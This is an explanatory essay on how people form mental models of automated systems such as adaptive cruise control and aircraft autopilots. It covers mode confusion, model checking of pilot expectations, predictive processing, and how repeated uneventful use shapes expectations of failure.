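# Mental models of automated systems: how repeated use shapes what people expect to fail, and whether knowing better prevents over-reliance

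## What a mental model of an automated system is

A mental model of an automated system is a user's internal representation of it, which they use to explain what the system is doing and predict what it will do. People form such models of autopilots, driver aids and AI assistants. The models matter most when a person supervises a machine that nearly always works well, because the person has to rely on a rough idea of the machine to judge when to step in.

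A driver on a motorway is using adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows to keep a gap behind a detected vehicle. For months, ACC has slowed the car whenever the vehicle ahead slowed, and it has brought the car to a halt in traffic jams. Now the vehicle ahead changes lane, revealing a broken-down van in the driver's lane. The driver expects ACC to brake, but in many cars it will not. Volvo warns in *Change of target and automatic braking with the Adaptive Cruise Control* that when ACC is following a vehicle at more than about 30 km/h and its target changes from a moving vehicle to a stationary one, it will ignore the stationary vehicle and select the stored speed. A car that had slowed behind the other vehicle could then accelerate towards the van.

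The driver's expectation is natural. Honda's *About Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow* describes a system that can slow and stop the car when a vehicle it has detected ahead stops. Tracking a vehicle until it stops is easier than detecting one that was already stopped, but the driver sees a stopped vehicle in both cases. Descriptions of the limit also vary. Mopar's *Cruise Control Systems* lists a stopped vehicle in a traffic jam among the things ACC does not react to. Volvo's *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations* links the problem to high speeds, for instance when the car catches up with a stationary queue. Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control* gives only a general caution that the system "may not respond to stopped vehicles".

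Many owners have shared the driver's belief. In a survey of early adopters by the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety research body, 43% of ACC owners wrongly thought the system would help them avoid a collision with a stopped vehicle in their lane. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reported on a survey in which 72% of the 370 ACC owners who responded did not know of the manufacturers' warnings about the system's limitations. These figures are old, and both the cars and their buyers have changed since.

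### Where the concept comes from

*Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* (Doyle and Ford, 1998) traces the idea of a mental model in psychology to Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik proposed that people predict events by imitating them in their heads. A person translates an outside event into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a claim about the world. Craik's example of a physical model was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations of various frequencies to reproduce the height of the tide. The device looks nothing like the sea, but it is a model because of what Craik called its relation-structure, meaning that it works in the same way as the tide in the respects that matter for the prediction. A creature that carries such a "small-scale model" of the world can try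 out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

The driver on the motorway goes through Craik's steps. The driver represents the van as "vehicle ahead, stopped", reasons that ACC brakes for vehicles ahead, and concludes that the car will slow. Craik also saw that this can go wrong, because a working model differs from the thing it imitates and so is bound to break down somewhere.

Craik was writing about thought in general. Engineers who studied how people steer and supervise machines took up the idea at least twenty years before cognitive psychologists did, according to *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985). The engineers mostly wanted to calculate human performance. For tightly constrained manual tasks, they often assumed that the operator's model matched the real system perfectly, so they only had to analyze the system. For pure monitoring, and for slow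 systems such as ships and process plants, they often assumed an imperfect model, but a model can be imperfect in endless ways, and they had little to justify choosing any one of them.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman watched people use devices and wrote in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) that people form a mental model "through interaction with a target system" and keep modifying it to get a workable result. The model need not be technically accurate, and usually is not. Norman also allowed for beliefs that come from instruction or inference, and noted that a user's technical background and experience of similar systems constrain the model.

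Norman's chapter also separates four things that are easy to run together:

- the target system, which Norman labels t: here, the ACC actually fitted to the car;
- the conceptual model, C(t): an account of the system that designers, engineers or teachers invent, and that they mean to be accurate, consistent and complete;
- the user's mental model, M(t): what the driver in fact believes about ACC;
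- the researcher's conceptualization of that mental model, C(M(t)): what a psychologist concludes the driver believes.

The danger on the motorway comes from the difference between the driver's mental model of the system and how the system actually works. An accurate description in the owner's manual doesn't correct that mental model if the owner never reads the warning.

The fourth item, C(M(t)), is needed because nobody can observe M(t) directly. Rouse and Morris reviewed the methods researchers use to study it and considered all of them partial. In one experiment they discuss, Kessel and Wickens had some people practise controlling a system by hand and others practise monitoring an automatic controller. Those who had practised by hand were better at monitoring afterwards, even though they no longer had the feel of the control stick to help them. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two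 groups had developed different mental models, but Rouse and Morris point out that such results give only indirect insight into what form a model takes. Asking people can also mislead researchers. Rouse and Morris cite process-control operators whose accounts of what they would do differed from what they did. The AAA Foundation's 43% is also a C(M(t)), since it records how owners answered a question.

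Rouse and Morris gave the definition that later writers quote most often in this field. They defined mental models by their use, as the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain its functioning and its observed state, and predict its future states. For ACC these come to:

- purpose: ACC exists to spare the driver constant work on the pedals;
- form: there is a sensor at the front of the car and a set of buttons on the steering wheel;
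- functioning: ACC measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and adjusts speed to hold it;
- present state: the car is slowing now because a lorry has moved into the lane;
- future state: when the lorry leaves, the car will speed up again.

The last two items supply the recognised state (what the user believes the system is doing now) and the predicted state (what the user's model implies it should be doing now or next). Rouse and Morris acknowledged a weakness in their definition. If a mental model is just whatever a person knows about a system, research on mental models can only show that people need to know something to do their jobs. They said their wording reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

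The definition does not separately cover system limits, which are conditions the system is not built to handle, whether or not it signals them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 literature review, includes an understanding of the system's limits and boundary conditions in what a good mental model provides. This understanding is probably the most important part for anyone supervising automation, and the driver's model of ACC lacks it.

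In 1993, ten years after Norman's chapter, Nancy Staggers and Anthony Norcio published a review of the concept. According to *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), they analysed the existing theories and explained what mental models mean in human-computer interaction. Doyle and Ford quote their description of mental models as "organized structures consisting of objects and their relationships". The earlier quotation about people forming models through interaction is from Norman's chapter.

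Researchers have never agreed on a definition of a mental model. Doyle and Ford found that they disagreed about whether mental models are lasting or fleeting, whether they consist of images or concepts, and whether people can report them. They came close to agreeing only that a model's structure mirrors the structure the person perceives in the system. They also disagreed about whether a person has one model of a system or several, which matters in practice. A driver might answer a questionnaire from memory of the manual but handle the car from habit. If those are two different models, correcting the driver's answers might not change how they drive.

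Researchers now routinely apply the concept to AI. An organiser of the workshop *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) recently completed a systematic review of 88 empirical studies on the subject.

### Six properties of mental models

Norman drew six general observations from watching people use calculators, computers, text editors, digital watches and cameras, and from the piloting of aircraft. He had studied text editors extensively but some of the other devices only informally, so the six are an experienced observer's generalisations, not experimental results. They apply to automation with little adjustment.

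Mental models are incomplete. The driver on the motorway has a rule for vehicles that slow down but none for a vehicle that was already stationary when it came into view.

People also have a severely limited ability to "run" their models, or work out in their heads what the system will do. A driver may know that ACC does not brake for stationary vehicles when travelling at speed, and that it returns to the stored speed when it has nothing to follow. But if the vehicle ahead pulls out and reveals a stopped one, the driver has only a second or two to combine those facts and conclude that the car is about to accelerate toward it, and may not do so in time.

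Mental models are unstable because people forget the details of a system, especially one they have not used for a while. A driver who read about the 30 km/h threshold when the car was new, and who uses ACC only on summer holidays, may remember that it brakes for cars but forget the threshold.

Mental models also lack firm boundaries. People confuse similar devices and attribute the features of one to another. Ford Authority (2022) reported that some overconfident owners in a study by AAA, the American motoring organisation, believed that ACC provides steering input. Steering input comes from a separate driver aid, which many cars offer alongside ACC. Hire cars must make this confusion more likely, since two systems with the same name can have different limits.

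Norman used "unscientific" to mean that people keep up superstitious habits they know are unnecessary, because the habits take little effort. He asked people to think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on several kinds of calculator. Users of stack calculators pressed the ENTER key more often than they needed to, and one explained that doing so was a superstition but felt more comfortable. A driver who cancels and resets ACC before every long stretch of motorway, knowing that the setting has not changed, is behaving similarly.

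Finally, mental models are parsimonious. People will do extra physical work to avoid thinking, especially when it lets them use one simple rule for several devices. Norman's calculator users pressed the CLEAR key repeatedly before each new problem on every machine, although only the simplest type needed clearing. Norman thought this sensible because it spared them from remembering which machine was which and guarded against slips. Similarly, a driver might switch off ACC at the first sign of a queue in any car. This takes one button press and saves the driver from learning what each car will stop for.

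### Functional and structural models

A functional model is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model is knowledge of how the system works inside. UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a brief set of notes, describes functional models as good for everyday use and structural models as good for breakdowns but difficult to acquire from use alone. The notes offer no data for this, but the case of adaptive cruise control (ACC) makes it plausible. After months of smooth following, a driver has learned that the car keeps its distance, but not how the software treats a van it has never followed.

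Some writers use the term "mental model" only for the structural kind. Carroll and Olson (1987), in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, divide what users know into simple sequences of actions, general methods for reaching a goal, and knowledge of how the system works, and call only the last a mental model. Their example of a simple sequence is from the Michigan Terminal System, an operating system whose users memorised nearly meaningless strings of commands to print a file. A user who knows only the string can print, but can't explain a failure or work out a command for a new task. Someone who knows how the system works can try an action mentally before choosing it. The wider usage, which includes functional knowledge, suits automation better, because most drivers and office workers will never know much about the insides of the systems they supervise but plainly have expectations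 about them.

Functional knowledge of adaptive cruise control (ACC) includes rules such as "Above 30 km/h, ACC may not brake for a vehicle that has already stopped." A driver who remembers this rule can deal with a broken-down van without knowing the reason for the rule. Structural knowledge includes that reason, which in many radar-based systems is that engineers filter out stationary objects at speed because road signs, bridges and parked cars would otherwise set off false braking. A driver who knows this can suspect that ACC may also miss a fallen load. But structural knowledge does not include everything in the functional rule. A radar engineer in an unfamiliar car may understand the filtering perfectly without knowing the speed at which it begins.

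### Trust, reliance, over-reliance and complacency

A mental model is a set of beliefs about a system. It influences trust and reliance, and is easily confused with them. Trust is the user's attitude that the system will do its job, and reliance is the act of leaving the job to it. Either can exist without the other. For example, a driver may trust adaptive cruise control but leave it off because he enjoys driving, and a clerk may use a program he distrusts because his employer requires it.

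Over-reliance means relying on a system more, or checking it less, than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Accepting a spelling corrector's changes unread is reasonable in a shopping list but reckless in a prescription, even though the software is equally reliable in both. Over-reliance depends on what the user does, not on the outcome, so a driver who reads messages for ten minutes while using adaptive cruise control has over-relied on it even if nothing goes wrong.

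Complacency is narrower than over-reliance. It means monitoring an automated system less than is warranted, usually after the system has performed well for a while. A driver who watches the road closely, sees a van ahead in good time and still waits too long for adaptive cruise control to brake has over-relied on the system without being complacent.

Surveys often measure one of these and get cited for another. For *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the AAA Foundation surveyed registered owners of selected 2016 and 2017 cars. Digital Trends reported that 29% of the drivers were comfortable paying attention to other activities while using adaptive cruise control. Comfort is an attitude, closer to trust than to reliance. In the same report, 30% of drivers with blind spot monitoring said they do not look back when they change lanes, and a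 quarter of those with rear cross-traffic alerts said they reverse without looking. Those answers describe reliance, and very likely over-reliance, although they are self-reported. None of the three figures measures what the drivers believed about the systems' limits, and some who do not look back may know that the sensor can miss a vehicle.

According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, instructions, explanations and experience shape a user's mental model, which in turn shapes trust and reliance. But other influences can outweigh the model. For example, a driver may know the manual's rule about stationary vehicles but never have met one in two hundred drives on the same motorway. When her phone buzzes, she looks down and leaves the road to adaptive cruise control for eight seconds. She is over-relying on the system even though her mental model is accurate.

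Another driver wrongly believes that adaptive cruise control (ACC) will brake for anything in the car's path. He learned to drive long before such systems existed, and he still moves his foot to the brake whenever he sees a queue of traffic. This habit keeps him safe even though his mental model is dangerously wrong. If the habit fades, nothing he believes about ACC would make him resume it.

Norman recorded a real case of poor understanding and careful use. One woman in his calculator study was unsure what the CLEAR key would erase, so she avoided the machine's memory and wrote her partial results on paper. Unlike the second driver, she knew her model had a gap. Norman observed that mental models include a sense of how certain each part is, and that doubts of this kind make people more cautious. On a questionnaire about the limits of ACC, the second driver would score poorly and the woman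 with the phone perfectly, but we would need a record of where each of them was looking to tell which was more likely to hit the van.

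## How users compare what a system is doing with what they predicted

Knowing a system's limits helps a driver only if she uses the knowledge at the right moment. To do that, she has to notice that the system is not doing what she expected. The comparison has roughly five steps, though people rarely go through them consciously:

1. The user picks up cues, such as a symbol on the dashboard, the sound of the engine or the movement of the car.
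2. From these cues the user recognises a state, for instance "ACC is following the car in front".
3. The user runs the mental model to get a predicted state, such as "ACC will slow down when that car does".
4. The user compares the two.
5. If they match, the user carries on. If they don't, the user acts, looks again or revises the model.

Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, include similar steps in their definition of a mental model, which consists of a perceived state, a set of possible actions, and the consequences of each action in each state, ranked by preference. They class adaptive cruise control (ACC) as "management by exception" because it controls speed until the driver detects something out of the ordinary and takes over. Only the driver compares what ACC is doing with what was expected.

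### A car lost on a bend

Suppose a driver believes that ACC follows the car ahead wherever the road goes. The driver has set it to 65 mph and is two seconds (about 45 metres) behind a car doing a steady 50. The road bends, and the car ahead leaves the sensor's field of view. ACC now has no car to follow, so it accelerates towards 65, gaining a little over 2 mph each second.

| Time since the sensor lost the car | What is happening | Recognised state | Predicted state |
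|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bend | ACC is following at 50 mph | Following at 50 | Following at 50 |
| 0 seconds | ACC switches to reaching 65 mph | Following at 50 | Following at 50 |
| 1 second | 52 mph; the gap has barely changed | A slight push: perhaps speeding up | Following at 50 |
| 3 seconds | 57 mph; gap about 40 m | Speeding up, car ahead getting closer | Following at 50 |
| 6.7 seconds | 65 mph; gap about 23 m | Closing fast | Following at 50 |

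At 0 seconds the recognised and predicted states agree, and both are wrong. The driver could find this out immediately if the dashboard has a symbol for a detected vehicle and she happens to see it vanish. Otherwise her first chance comes about a second later, when she feels her car accelerate. If she misses that too, she has to notice the car ahead growing larger, which it does slowly at first. After three seconds, a collision is still more than 13 seconds away at the current closing speed. By the time her car reaches 65 mph, the collision is less than four seconds away.

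Some evidence suggests that people cannot use the earliest part of an approaching vehicle's apparent growth. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) describes a computer model of drivers' emergency reactions. The model included a threshold below which simulated drivers could not perceive this growth. When the researchers removed the threshold, the model no longer reproduced human braking times behind another vehicle.

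A driver who knows that adaptive cruise control (ACC) can lose track of the car ahead on bends predicts before a bend that her car will keep following at 50 but may speed up. When it does speed up, she has allowed for that and may already have her foot over the brake.

### Four ways the comparison fails

The driver in the table has a wrong model, which a little more knowledge can correct directly. Mauro writes in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that pilots don't need the engineering details of their automation, but must know where its information comes from, what it controls and what its target is. For ACC, this means knowing that the sensor has a limited view ahead, that the system controls speed, and that its target is 65 mph when there is no car to follow. A driver who put these facts together could work out what might happen on a bend without having experienced it.

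A driver can also understand how a system works and still be wrong about what it is doing. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how this happened to Degani with ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed without watching for other cars. On a rainy night, Degani set it to 40 mph in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and by then he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He took his exit and lifted his foot to let the car slow down before a curve into a busy intersection. When the speed fell just below 40 mph, the cruise control started driving the car again. Degani lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which was empty at the time.

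Andre and Degani argue that to anticipate what a machine will do next, a user needs a complete and accurate model of its states and transitions, awareness of the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to keep track of the current state. The controls in Degani's car did not show the current state. They looked the same whether the cruise control was merely switched on or was engaged and would take over when the speed fell to 40 mph. If the driver lifted their foot, the car would keep slowing in the first case but hold 40 mph in the second. A driver who didn't remember which state the cruise control was in could not work it out from the controls, even with a perfect understanding of the system. An indicator light solves this problem, and a driver who understands the system knows where to look and what the light means.

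Sometimes the driver makes no comparison. She is reading a message when the sensor loses the car, and she notices neither the symbol nor the push. Goodrich and Boer account for this by distinguishing an "enabled" mental model, which influences behaviour, from an "engaged" one, which holds the person's attention and takes in new information. People can control something without attending to it. Knowing the system's limits does little to solve this problem. A driver who knows that bends can cause problems for the system might put her phone down when she sees one coming, but she has to see it, and many system limits occur without a visible cue beforehand.

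Finally, a driver may notice the mismatch and explain it away, or act on it too late. ACC often speeds up a little to close a gap, so she may assume that this explains the push and wait for it to stop. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) summarises work on cockpits by Hourizi and Johnson, who blame many surprises on this sort of confirmation bias, in which people select the evidence that fits the mode they think they are in. Knowing about bends gives the driver another explanation for the push, so she should be less likely to assume that ACC is closing a gap. That knowledge can't do much about a slow response, and some drivers in experiments looked straight at a hazard and still did not act. Part of the delay is physical. In the 2025 model of collision avoidance, removing the time it takes to move a foot between pedals made braking about 0.2 seconds faster.

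Better knowledge therefore works well against a wrong mental model, helps only partly with misreading and explaining away, and does little for inattention and slowness. Mauro similarly traces automation surprises in aviation mainly to inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's present state. He argues that the two need different remedies because a pilot's stored knowledge is only a framework that the pilot has to keep filling with current information.

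### Running the system and the mental model side by side

Computer scientists have automated this comparison. They describe the system as a state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it between them. They describe the user's mental model as a second state machine, feed both the same events, and look for a point where the two differ.

If the system is in state s and the mental model is in state m, an event e moves the pair (s, m) to (s′, m′), where s′ is the system's next state and m′ is the state the user would now predict. The analyst specifies which pairs count as agreeing. An automation surprise is possible if some sequence of events leads from the starting pair to one that does not agree. On the bend, the event "sensor loses the car" moves ACC from "following" to "speeding up", but the driver's model stays at "following".

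*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied this to an incident Everett Palmer reported from a NASA study, in which twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function, and began climbing in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb. A little above 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered a levelling-off mode to stop the climb at 5,000 feet, and disarmed capture because the new mode had taken over its job. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to climb faster, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with no altitude limit. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't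 arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The only sign of the danger had been one word disappearing from a display window. The captain's explanation was also wrong, because capture had armed and then disarmed.

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: which of four climb modes it is in, and whether capture is armed. The mental model needed only one, which is whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. In this model, arming capture sets a limit, and the limit stays until the aircraft gets there or the pilot cancels it. The levelling-off mode doesn't appear. That omission is not automatically a mistake, because a good mental model leaves out details that the user doesn't need. The two machines agree as long as this holds:

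pilot expects a limit = (capture is armed) or (the autopilot is in levelling-off mode)

Rushby then gave both machines to Murφ, a program that tries events in every possible order and checks the condition after each one. It found a violation in 0.24 seconds, on a computer of the late 1990s:

| Event | Climb mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
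| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

In the third row, the levelling-off mode still provides the limit, so the machines match. In the last row, nothing provides the limit, so they differ. Comparing the machines therefore reveals the captain's error without a captain taking part.

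Fixing the design was harder than finding the fault. Nancy Leveson and Palmer, who had analysed the same incident by hand, suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. Rushby made that change, but Murφ found that a pilot who pressed "altitude hold" during the climb would now disarm capture while still expecting it to work later. Rushby then changed the design so that altitude hold only suspended capture. Murφ found another disagreement, in which a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling off would believe the limit was cancelled, although the aircraft would still level off. After Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling off, Murφ searched all seven remaining states and found no disagreement.

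This kind of search, called model checking, covers every combination of events in the simplified description, while a test pilot in a simulator can try only a few. Rushby said he did not know whether the description matched the real autopilot.

The same method can represent a forgetful pilot. Rushby added an event that could flip the simulated pilot's belief at any time, and Murφ found errors everywhere. Rushby then added a cockpit light that shows when capture is armed and had the pilot reset her belief from it before every action. The pilot could now predict the result of each action, however often she forgot. But the simulated pilot always looks at the light. Rushby acknowledged that the approach leaves out excessive demands on attention and difficulty in recalling the right model, so it deals mostly with the first two of the four failures.

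### Defining mode confusion exactly

A mode is one of the distinct ways a system can behave, such as vertical speed or levelling off. Rushby uses "mode confusion" to mean that the system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the operator did not predict. Mode confusion often comes first. The captain was wrong about the autopilot from the moment he turned the wheel, but wasn't surprised until 5,000 feet.

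Andre and Degani define mode awareness as the operator's knowledge and understanding of the system's current and future status and behaviour in a given mode, and they attribute mode errors to its loss. They consider an interface badly designed if the same display and the same action can lead to two different results, as they can with Degani's cruise control.

Bredereke and Lankenau thought the existing definitions of automation surprise were too loose and offered a mathematical one. REQ is the system's behaviour, and SENSE(REQ) is that behaviour as the user perceives it. REQᴹ is the user's mental model of the system, and SENSEᴹ is the user's model of their own senses. An automation surprise occurs if and only if SENSE(REQ) is not a "failures refinement" of SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ), meaning that the user perceives the system doing something the mental model rules out or failing to do something it requires.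 A telephone that stays silent after someone dials a number is an example of the second kind.

They define mode confusion as an automation surprise about behaviour that matters for safety. This is narrower than Rushby's usage in one respect, since it excludes harmless mistakes about a mode. The term more commonly means a mistaken belief that may cause an automation surprise, not the surprise itself.

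Under this definition, the mental model doesn't have to match the system exactly. A driver who believes "on a bend, ACC may keep the car or lose it" has allowed for both outcomes, so neither can surprise her. But Bredereke and Lankenau warn that a user who has to keep several possibilities in mind can easily lose track of them. A mismatch can also exist before the user is able to notice it. In a small example of theirs, the system and the mental model diverge after the second input, but the outputs remain identical until the fourth, so even a fully attentive user can't detect the mismatch before then.

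### The mental model has to be assumed

Murφ needs two state machines to compare an autopilot with a pilot's mental model of it. Engineers can describe the autopilot from its specification, but a pilot's mental model has no such specification. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still lists extracting an accurate mental model from an operator as a challenge.

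Bredereke and Lankenau tested this on a wheelchair robot called Rolland, which its user steers with a joystick while software brakes for obstacles and steers around them. They used Lankenau's own mental model of the wheelchair. Running the program revealed an error in it, even though he had driven the wheelchair extensively and had seen its source code. He believed that the wheels straightened whenever the chair stopped, so that he could not turn them while standing still. In fact he could, and in a tight space this might determine whether the chair could get past an obstacle. Bredereke and Lankenau attributed the error to his having simplified his model too far.

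They fixed the problem by correcting Lankenau's belief, and after some other repairs the program proved that no mode confusions remained. The proof covered about 100,000 states, but they point out that it holds only for Lankenau and only while his mental model stays the same. A different user would need a new proof, and Lankenau might need one too after a few months away from the wheelchair.

One way to model what users expect is to use a system they already know. Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024) did this when they analysed the Boeing 737 MAX after its two fatal accidents. They reasoned that pilots would expect the new aircraft to behave like the previous 737, so they compared the two. On the earlier model, pulling back on the control column stopped the motor that was trimming the nose down. On the MAX as first designed, pulling back did not stop the motor if the command came from a new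 automatic function called MCAS, and no display showed the pilots which function was responsible.

Rushby defends assumed models on the grounds that the method is meant to find bad designs, not to explain any particular person. In a later passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, Rushby argued that most reported surprises come from automation so poorly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". This argument is persuasive for an autopilot whose capture function disarms itself, but less helpful for ACC on a bend, where an accurate model is easy to state and it is uncertain how many drivers have it and whether they use it.

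### Prediction as a continuous process

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) describes the comparison as continuous and a matter of degree, whereas a prediction in a state machine is either right or wrong. The paper applies the theory of predictive processing to driving. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and responds to the prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and what arrives. A driver who is used to adaptive cruise control (ACC) implicitly predicts how the car ahead will grow in her view and how the slowing will feel as ACC brakes. If ACC fails to brake, she reacts to the missing deceleration and to the car's unexpected growth in view.

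A driver can resolve a prediction error by changing the prediction ("ACC must be closing the gap") or by braking, which changes the input. On this view, explaining away a mismatch is an ordinary part of perception, though the explanation is sometimes wrong.

The theory also gives each prediction a precision, which is the inverse of its variance and represents how certain the driver is. The brain weights errors by precision:

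weighted error = (input − prediction) ÷ variance

Suppose two drivers on the bend both predict zero acceleration and both feel a push of 1 m/s². One has used this ACC every day and expects a variance of only 0.04. The other is in a jerky hire car and expects a variance of 1. The push produces a weighted error of 25 for the first driver and 1 for the second, so the first should find it far more striking.

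But the first driver is also less likely to be checking. Engström and colleagues treat trust in automation as the precision of the driver's predictions about it, and monitoring as a way to reduce uncertainty. To a driver who is already certain, a glance at the dashboard seems to offer nothing. This explains why drivers sometimes don't make the comparison at all, which the state machines leave out. It also suggests that a confident driver might respond strongly to a push she can feel, yet miss a symbol she would have to look for.

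A driver can know how a system fails and still misjudge how often it does. Suppose she knows that adaptive cruise control can lose track of the car ahead on bends, but thinks this happens on one bend in ten thousand when the true figure is one in fifty. A state machine of her beliefs would contain the correct transition and pass every check. Engström and colleagues call this "false certainty" and distinguish it from bad luck, in which the driver's estimate is accurate and the rare event happens anyway. They also describe the opposite error, false uncertainty, which tends to make people safer. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, crashes dropped and took two years to return to their old level. Engström and colleagues attribute this to drivers no longer trusting their predictions, though special precautions around the changeover may have contributed.

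Their account can also explain why a driver ignores a strong cue. In one near-crash, a driver approached a truck that was about to leave the road. The truck loomed larger, but she did not slow down, presumably because she expected it to be gone before she arrived. Then another vehicle blocked the truck's exit. An investigator who looked only at the looming might have called her reaction slow. On this account, the early looming matched her prediction, which failed only when the truck should have cleared the road and hadn't.

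The driver's expectation is an assumption, because nobody measured it. *Great expectations* is a theoretical paper, and a theory with adjustable predictions and confidence can fit many events in hindsight. The 2025 model of collision avoidance provides a harder test of related ideas. It simulates drivers who change their plan once surprise passes a threshold, and their reaction times were compared with those of real people. The fit is imperfect, because when another vehicle came in from the side, the simulated drivers steered slightly too late and braked too early, and moving the threshold could not correct both. Those drivers were also controlling their own cars, so the results provide little direct evidence about people supervising ACC.

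Engström and colleagues use predictive processing to extend the mental model into one that generates sensory predictions, so the two accounts differ mainly in how they describe the comparison. The state machines better explain surprises that depend on an exact sequence of events, such as arming capture, nearing the altitude and turning a wheel. Designers can use them to find these surprises before anyone has flown the aircraft, and to identify when a display lacks information the pilot needs. Predictive processing is of little help in finding such sequences, but it better explains when a person will look, how large a mismatch has to be before she reacts, and why two drivers with the same knowledge of bends might brake at different times.

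## How repeated use becomes an expectation about failure

A driver may think that adaptive cruise control (ACC) loses the car ahead on only one bend in ten thousand. Owner's manuals rarely give a failure rate, so most drivers rely mainly on their own use of the system, in which nearly everything has gone well. Even a perfectly rational person could learn only a limited amount from that record. Working out that limit helps distinguish mistakes caused by the record from mistakes in the driver's reasoning.

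### A learner who only counts

Suppose a learner assumes that every use carries the same unknown chance of failure. Her belief before the first use is called a prior, and a Beta(a, b) distribution is a convenient way to write it down. In effect, a is the number of successes she imagines having seen already, and b is the number of failures. After s real successes and f real failures:

expected reliability = (a + s) ÷ (a + b + s + f)

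Her expected failure rate is 1 minus this figure. With a uniform prior (a = 1, b = 1), she initially considers every failure rate equally likely, so she expects the system to fail half the time.

If the system really fails once in 200 uses on average, the chance of seeing no failure in n uses is 0.995ⁿ.

| Uses | Chance of having seen no failure | Failure rate expected by a learner who has seen none |
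|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 1.9% |
| 200 | 37% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 13% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The true failure rate is 0.5%. After 50 uses without a failure, the learner expects almost four times that rate, and after 200 she is about right. She becomes overconfident only if she continues without a failure, which few users do. On average, people who have used the system 400 times still expect a failure rate of about 0.75%, which is too high. Counting alone therefore need not make users overconfident.

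A strong prior can keep a driver's expected failure rate too low even after he has seen failures at the true rate. Suppose a driver starts with a prior equivalent to a = 999 successes and b = 1 failure, so he expects one failure in a thousand uses. He then has one failure in his first 200 uses, which matches the true rate of 0.5%, but his expected failure rate rises only to 0.17%. Such confidence might come from other people. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe drivers as forming an initial mental model before they use a system, partly from the media and from people they know.

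### Where a system fails matters more than how often

Real failures are seldom spread evenly over all uses. Suppose the system always fails in one condition, such as when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one, and never fails otherwise. Suppose also that the driver meets this condition once in 200 uses.

The overall failure rate is still 0.5%, so a driver who pools all her experience reaches the same estimate as before. She puts the chance of failure at about 0.5% both when the stationary vehicle appears, where the system always fails, and in ordinary traffic, where it never does. Her estimate is right on average but wrong in both situations, and further use would not improve it.

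A learner who keeps a separate count for stationary vehicles does much better. With a uniform prior, she expects the system to fail half the time before she has encountered one, because she knows she has no experience of them, and that is enough reason to cover the brake. Her estimate rises to 67% after one failure and 75% after two. Reaching 95% would take 18 failures, or about 3,600 uses, and she would be lucky to survive them all, whereas one sentence in the manual could tell her the same thing on the first day.

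To keep a separate count, a driver has to know which condition to count. If she doesn't distinguish a vehicle that stops from one that was already stopped, she may conclude from a failure only that "ACC sometimes doesn't brake". But if she keeps a separate count for every bend in every kind of weather, she will use the system too few times in each condition to learn much about any of them.

Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations in which a driver has been able to assess the system, not by time or distance. A driver who has used a system only on wide motorway curves may still be inexperienced, even after many such curves. On this view, two hundred uneventful drives on one motorway give a commuter very little experience, though the commuter might cite them as grounds for confidence.

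Knowing where a system fails also lets people save their attention for the situations where it is likely to fail. A driver who knows only the overall failure rate can't tell when to watch more closely. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which players earned nothing on average either by accepting every AI recommendation or by checking every one. They could profit only by learning where the AI went wrong.

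### Rare events in decisions from experience

People don't keep counts like these, and psychologists have proposed several accounts of what people do instead. One comes from research on gambling. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of options. Half the students read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

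The choice most like supervising a reliable machine was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Rare gains also had less influence on the students who learned from experience. Offered either 3 points for certain or a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of those who read the description gambled, compared with 20% of those who had pressed buttons.

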